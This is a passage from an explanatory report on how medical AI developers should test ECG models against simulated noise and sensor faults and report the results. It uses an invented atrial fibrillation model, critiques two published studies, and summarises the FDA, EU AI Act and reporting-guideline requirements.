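### A reporting table

The table below sets out what a paper should report, filled in for an invented model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

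| Item | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Task | Detect atrial fibrillation in 30-second, single-lead ECGs from a handheld device at one hospital |
| Faults and physical causes | Muscle noise (tense or shivering hands), baseline wander (breathing), electrode motion (fingers sliding on the contacts) |
| Simulators and parameters | Muscle noise: Gaussian noise limited to 20–100 Hz. Baseline wander: a sine wave at 0.15–0.4 Hz. Electrode motion: recorded noise from the MIT-BIH database, in testing only. The software adds every fault before the device's own filter |
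| Altered share | 20% of each class, half with muscle noise and half with baseline wander. Altered versions replace the originals, with a new random choice in every epoch |
| Severity | Signal-to-noise ratio drawn evenly from 6 to 24 decibels in training; 12 and 6 decibels in testing |
| Order of splitting | Patients first (8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation, 1,042 for testing), then faults |
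| Results per fault and severity | See the next table |
| Cost on clean data | Sensitivity fell from 93.5% to 93.0%, and specificity from 96.0% to 95.0% |
| Patient subgroups | Under muscle noise at 6 decibels, specificity was 90.0% in 640 patients under 75 and 85.0% in 160 older patients |
| Real faults | 150 recordings from other patients at the same hospital, which staff had repeated because of interference |
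| Rejection rate | The quality check rejected 42 of 1,042 test recordings (4.0%), 10 of them from patients with atrial fibrillation |
| Not tested | Other hospitals, clinical use |

Of the remaining 1,000 test patients, 200 have atrial fibrillation. The next table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals only for the model trained with noise. A full report would give intervals for both models.

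| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity, clean training | Specificity, clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.0% (88.6–95.8) | 95.0% (93.3–96.3) | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Muscle noise, 12 dB | 92.0% (87.4–95.0) | 93.0% (91.0–94.6) | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Muscle noise, 6 dB | 90.0% (85.1–93.4) | 89.0% (86.6–91.0) | 88.0% | 76.0% |
| Baseline wander, 12 dB | 93.0% (88.6–95.8) | 95.0% (93.3–96.3) | 93.0% | 95.5% |
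| Baseline wander, 6 dB | 92.0% (87.4–95.0) | 94.0% (92.1–95.4) | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Electrode motion, 12 dB (not in training) | 89.0% (83.9–92.6) | 85.0% (82.4–87.3) | 88.5% | 84.0% |
| Electrode motion, 6 dB (not in training) | 85.0% (79.4–89.3) | 72.0% (68.8–75.0) | 84.5% | 70.5% |
| Real interference | 83.3% (66.4–92.7) | 76.7% (68.3–83.3) | 83.3% | 73.3% |

Training with noise prevented 104 false alarms among 800 patients under the stronger muscle noise, but only 12 under electrode motion of the same strength. The developers could write:

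> In 1,000 patients at one hospital, sensitivity was at least 90% and specificity at least 89% under simulated muscle noise and baseline wander at signal-to-noise ratios down to 6 decibels. Specificity fell to 72% under recorded electrode noise and to 77% on recordings with real interference.

The main results leave out the 42 rejected recordings. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance for manufacturers, recommends a worst-case analysis that counts every rejected case as an error. Counting the rejected recordings this way would lower sensitivity on clean data from 93.0% to 88.6% (186 of 210) and specificity from 95.0% to 91.3% (760 of 832).

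The six simulated tests all use the same 1,000 patients. If the developers pooled the results and calculated a confidence interval as if they had 6,000 patients, the interval could be too narrow by a factor of up to about 2.4, the square root of 6. FDA asks manufacturers to account for repeated observations of the same patient, for example with the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random samples of the patients. Each sample should include all the recordings from every patient drawn.

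### A careful claim and an overextended one

*A Blockchain-Enabled Federated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Secure Wearable Biosensor-Based Health Monitoring*, published in August 2026, is a good example of careful wording. Its model was trained on synthetic vital signs and clinical text, and the data were altered only in testing. Accuracy was 99.2% on unaltered data, and also 99.2% with Gaussian noise at 10% of each vital sign's standard deviation, with 30% of vital signs missing, and with gradual sensor drift.

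The paper states that the finding "does not establish equivalent robustness in real clinical environments". The abstract includes the same restriction, which matters because many readers will see only the abstract. It describes the results as a proof of concept and calls for validation on real data before clinical use.

The study's other results support this caution. Reversing the order of the readings left accuracy at 99.2%, so the model apparently made little use of whether a patient was improving or deteriorating. It relied heavily on the text. A version trained without the text model reached only 89.6%, which suggests text may have compensated for some of the damaged vital signs.

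With corrupted text, accuracy fell to 65.9% and the F1 score to 79.4%. This combination is possible only if the model correctly identified almost none of the normal records, so it was probably labelling nearly everything abnormal. It also implies that at least 65% of the records in this test were abnormal, compared with 57% in the main test set, a difference the paper doesn't explain. Even a well-worded claim therefore needs results for each class and a description of each test set.

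Lee and colleagues claimed more than their evidence supports in their study of AiTiALVSD, the software that detects a weak heart muscle from ECGs. They write that their tests underscore its "clinical deployment readiness" and show "steadfast performance in diverse clinical settings". The tests used ECGs from one hospital, recorded on two machine models from the same manufacturer, with noise and electrode swaps added by computer. The researchers acknowledge the single hospital as a limitation and call for studies at several centres, but a reader who remembers only the claim would think those studies had already been done.

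They also describe performance under every kind of noise except muscle noise as statistically consistent with performance on the original ECGs, because the confidence intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals don't show that two results are the same, especially when both come from the same patients. The lowest sensitivity under noise was 81.2%, compared with 89.8% without it, so the model missed about eight more of the 98 patients with the condition. The share of positive results that were correct under muscle noise suggests that this drop came from one of the other kinds of noise, which they had described as consistent.

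The seven ECGs that the quality check removed may also matter. The planned sample of 688 included 103 patients with the condition and 585 without it, while the final analysis had 98 and 583. If the original sample matched the plan, the check removed five patients with the condition and only two without it. Counting all seven as errors would lower sensitivity from 89.8% to 85.4% and barely change specificity.

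The evidence would support the claim that "in 681 patients at one hospital, the AUC-ROC stayed at or above 0.950 under six kinds of simulated noise, but simulated muscle noise reduced specificity from 94% to 85% at the fixed threshold."

### What rules, standards and guidelines ask

Official rules rarely require developers to test models on simulated faults. The main exception is ANSI/AAMI EC57, an old American standard for testing ECG algorithms that detect heartbeats and rhythm problems. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, STARD-AI (2025) for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CONSORT-AI (2020) for clinical trials.

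| Document | Status | Simulated-fault results |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft from January 2025, not binding | Accepted as part of the evidence, not specifically required |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with a later start date for medical devices | Unmentioned, although they could support a manufacturer's case |
| ANSI/AAMI EC57 | Voluntary standard | Required for the algorithms it covers |
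| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting guideline | Unmentioned |
| STARD-AI | Reporting guideline | Unmentioned |
| CONSORT-AI | Reporting guideline | Unmentioned |

In its draft, FDA asks manufacturers to assess robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use, "as appropriate", depending on the risk. It says random noise, rotation and changes in light can affect an image classifier, particularly one that uses an ordinary smartphone camera. It accepts simulated data in studies of whether a device gives consistent results on repeated measurements.

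Several other recommendations apply to noise injection. Manufacturers should describe any data augmentation, and explain how they generated synthetic data and why it suits its purpose. They should generally test on data from sites that supplied no development data, and should process test data only in ways that match real use. This suggests keeping artificial noise out of the main test set and reporting results with simulated faults separately. If losing an input could stop the device from producing a result, manufacturers should explain this in the labelling.

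FDA also warns that a strict quality check can make a model look more accurate by discarding difficult cases along with the bad recordings.

FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in July 2026. It had put the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority part of its guidance plan for fiscal year 2026. FDA's related *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final. Under such a plan, FDA authorises a manufacturer's planned changes in advance. For example, a company that expects muscle noise to cause trouble could propose retraining its model on muscle noise and specify the tests the new version must pass.

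In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper covers evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards but sets no current requirements, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It lists backup systems as one way to achieve this, but sets no test, noise level or acceptable drop in performance. Medical AI generally counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness the provider has tested and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.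 A provider could meet part of this duty with a table of results by fault type and severity.

Xian and colleagues find that the Act has too little detail to guide testing in particular medical fields. As adopted in 2024, it applies these rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers can find the date in force in the Act's current consolidated text.

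The test databases in the ECG standard EC57 include the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database. Its noisy ECGs count as simulated faults because they were made by adding real recorded noise to clean ECGs. The standard covers algorithms that find and classify heartbeats, so passing its noise test provides little evidence that a neural network that detects a weak heart muscle is robust to noise. Developers of such a network can still use the noise recordings.

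The relevant reporting guidelines don't require papers to describe simulated faults, but some of their items apply to real faults. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should describe how users should assess and handle poor or unavailable inputs, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key patient groups. STARD-AI builds on an earlier guideline under which researchers should report how they handled missing and inconclusive test results, which would include rejected recordings. Under CONSORT-AI, trial authors should analyse the system's errors and report how they handled poor or missing inputs.

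These documents let developers choose which faults and severities to test. A statement that a product complies with Article 15 or that a paper follows TRIPOD+AI therefore doesn't show which faults the model can handle, so hospitals should ask for the test results.

### When simulation is the better test

Some faults are too rare or too dangerous to collect on demand. Nobody could ethically detach a patient's electrodes during a cardiac arrest to see how the alarm software responds. For such faults, a good simulation may be the only evidence available before the software is used, and it is much better than no evidence.

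Simulation also lets developers control how severe a fault is. They can test the same patients at every noise level, whereas real recordings differ in patient, fault and severity. In the invented ECG model, specificity under electrode motion fell from 85% at 12 decibels to 72% at 6. If the clinic needs at least 80%, the developers can test at each decibel in between to find where specificity drops below that, then set the quality check to reject noisier recordings.

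A poor result in a simulated test can be more informative than a good one. If mild, realistic noise doubles a model's false alarms, the developers have a strong reason to fix the model before a hospital uses it. If the noise has no effect, the simulation may have been too easy. This was probably true of the simulated head movements that were compared with PMoC3D's real ones. Failing on an unrealistic fault, such as random black and white dots in a CT scan, matters less.

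Real recordings can show whether a simulated breaking point is accurate. Developers could ask a few dozen volunteers to slide their fingers on the ECG contacts while a second, undisturbed device records the same heartbeats. If the model starts to fail at a signal-to-noise ratio of 13 decibels with real noise, rather than the 10 found in simulation, the quality check should reject recordings below 13.
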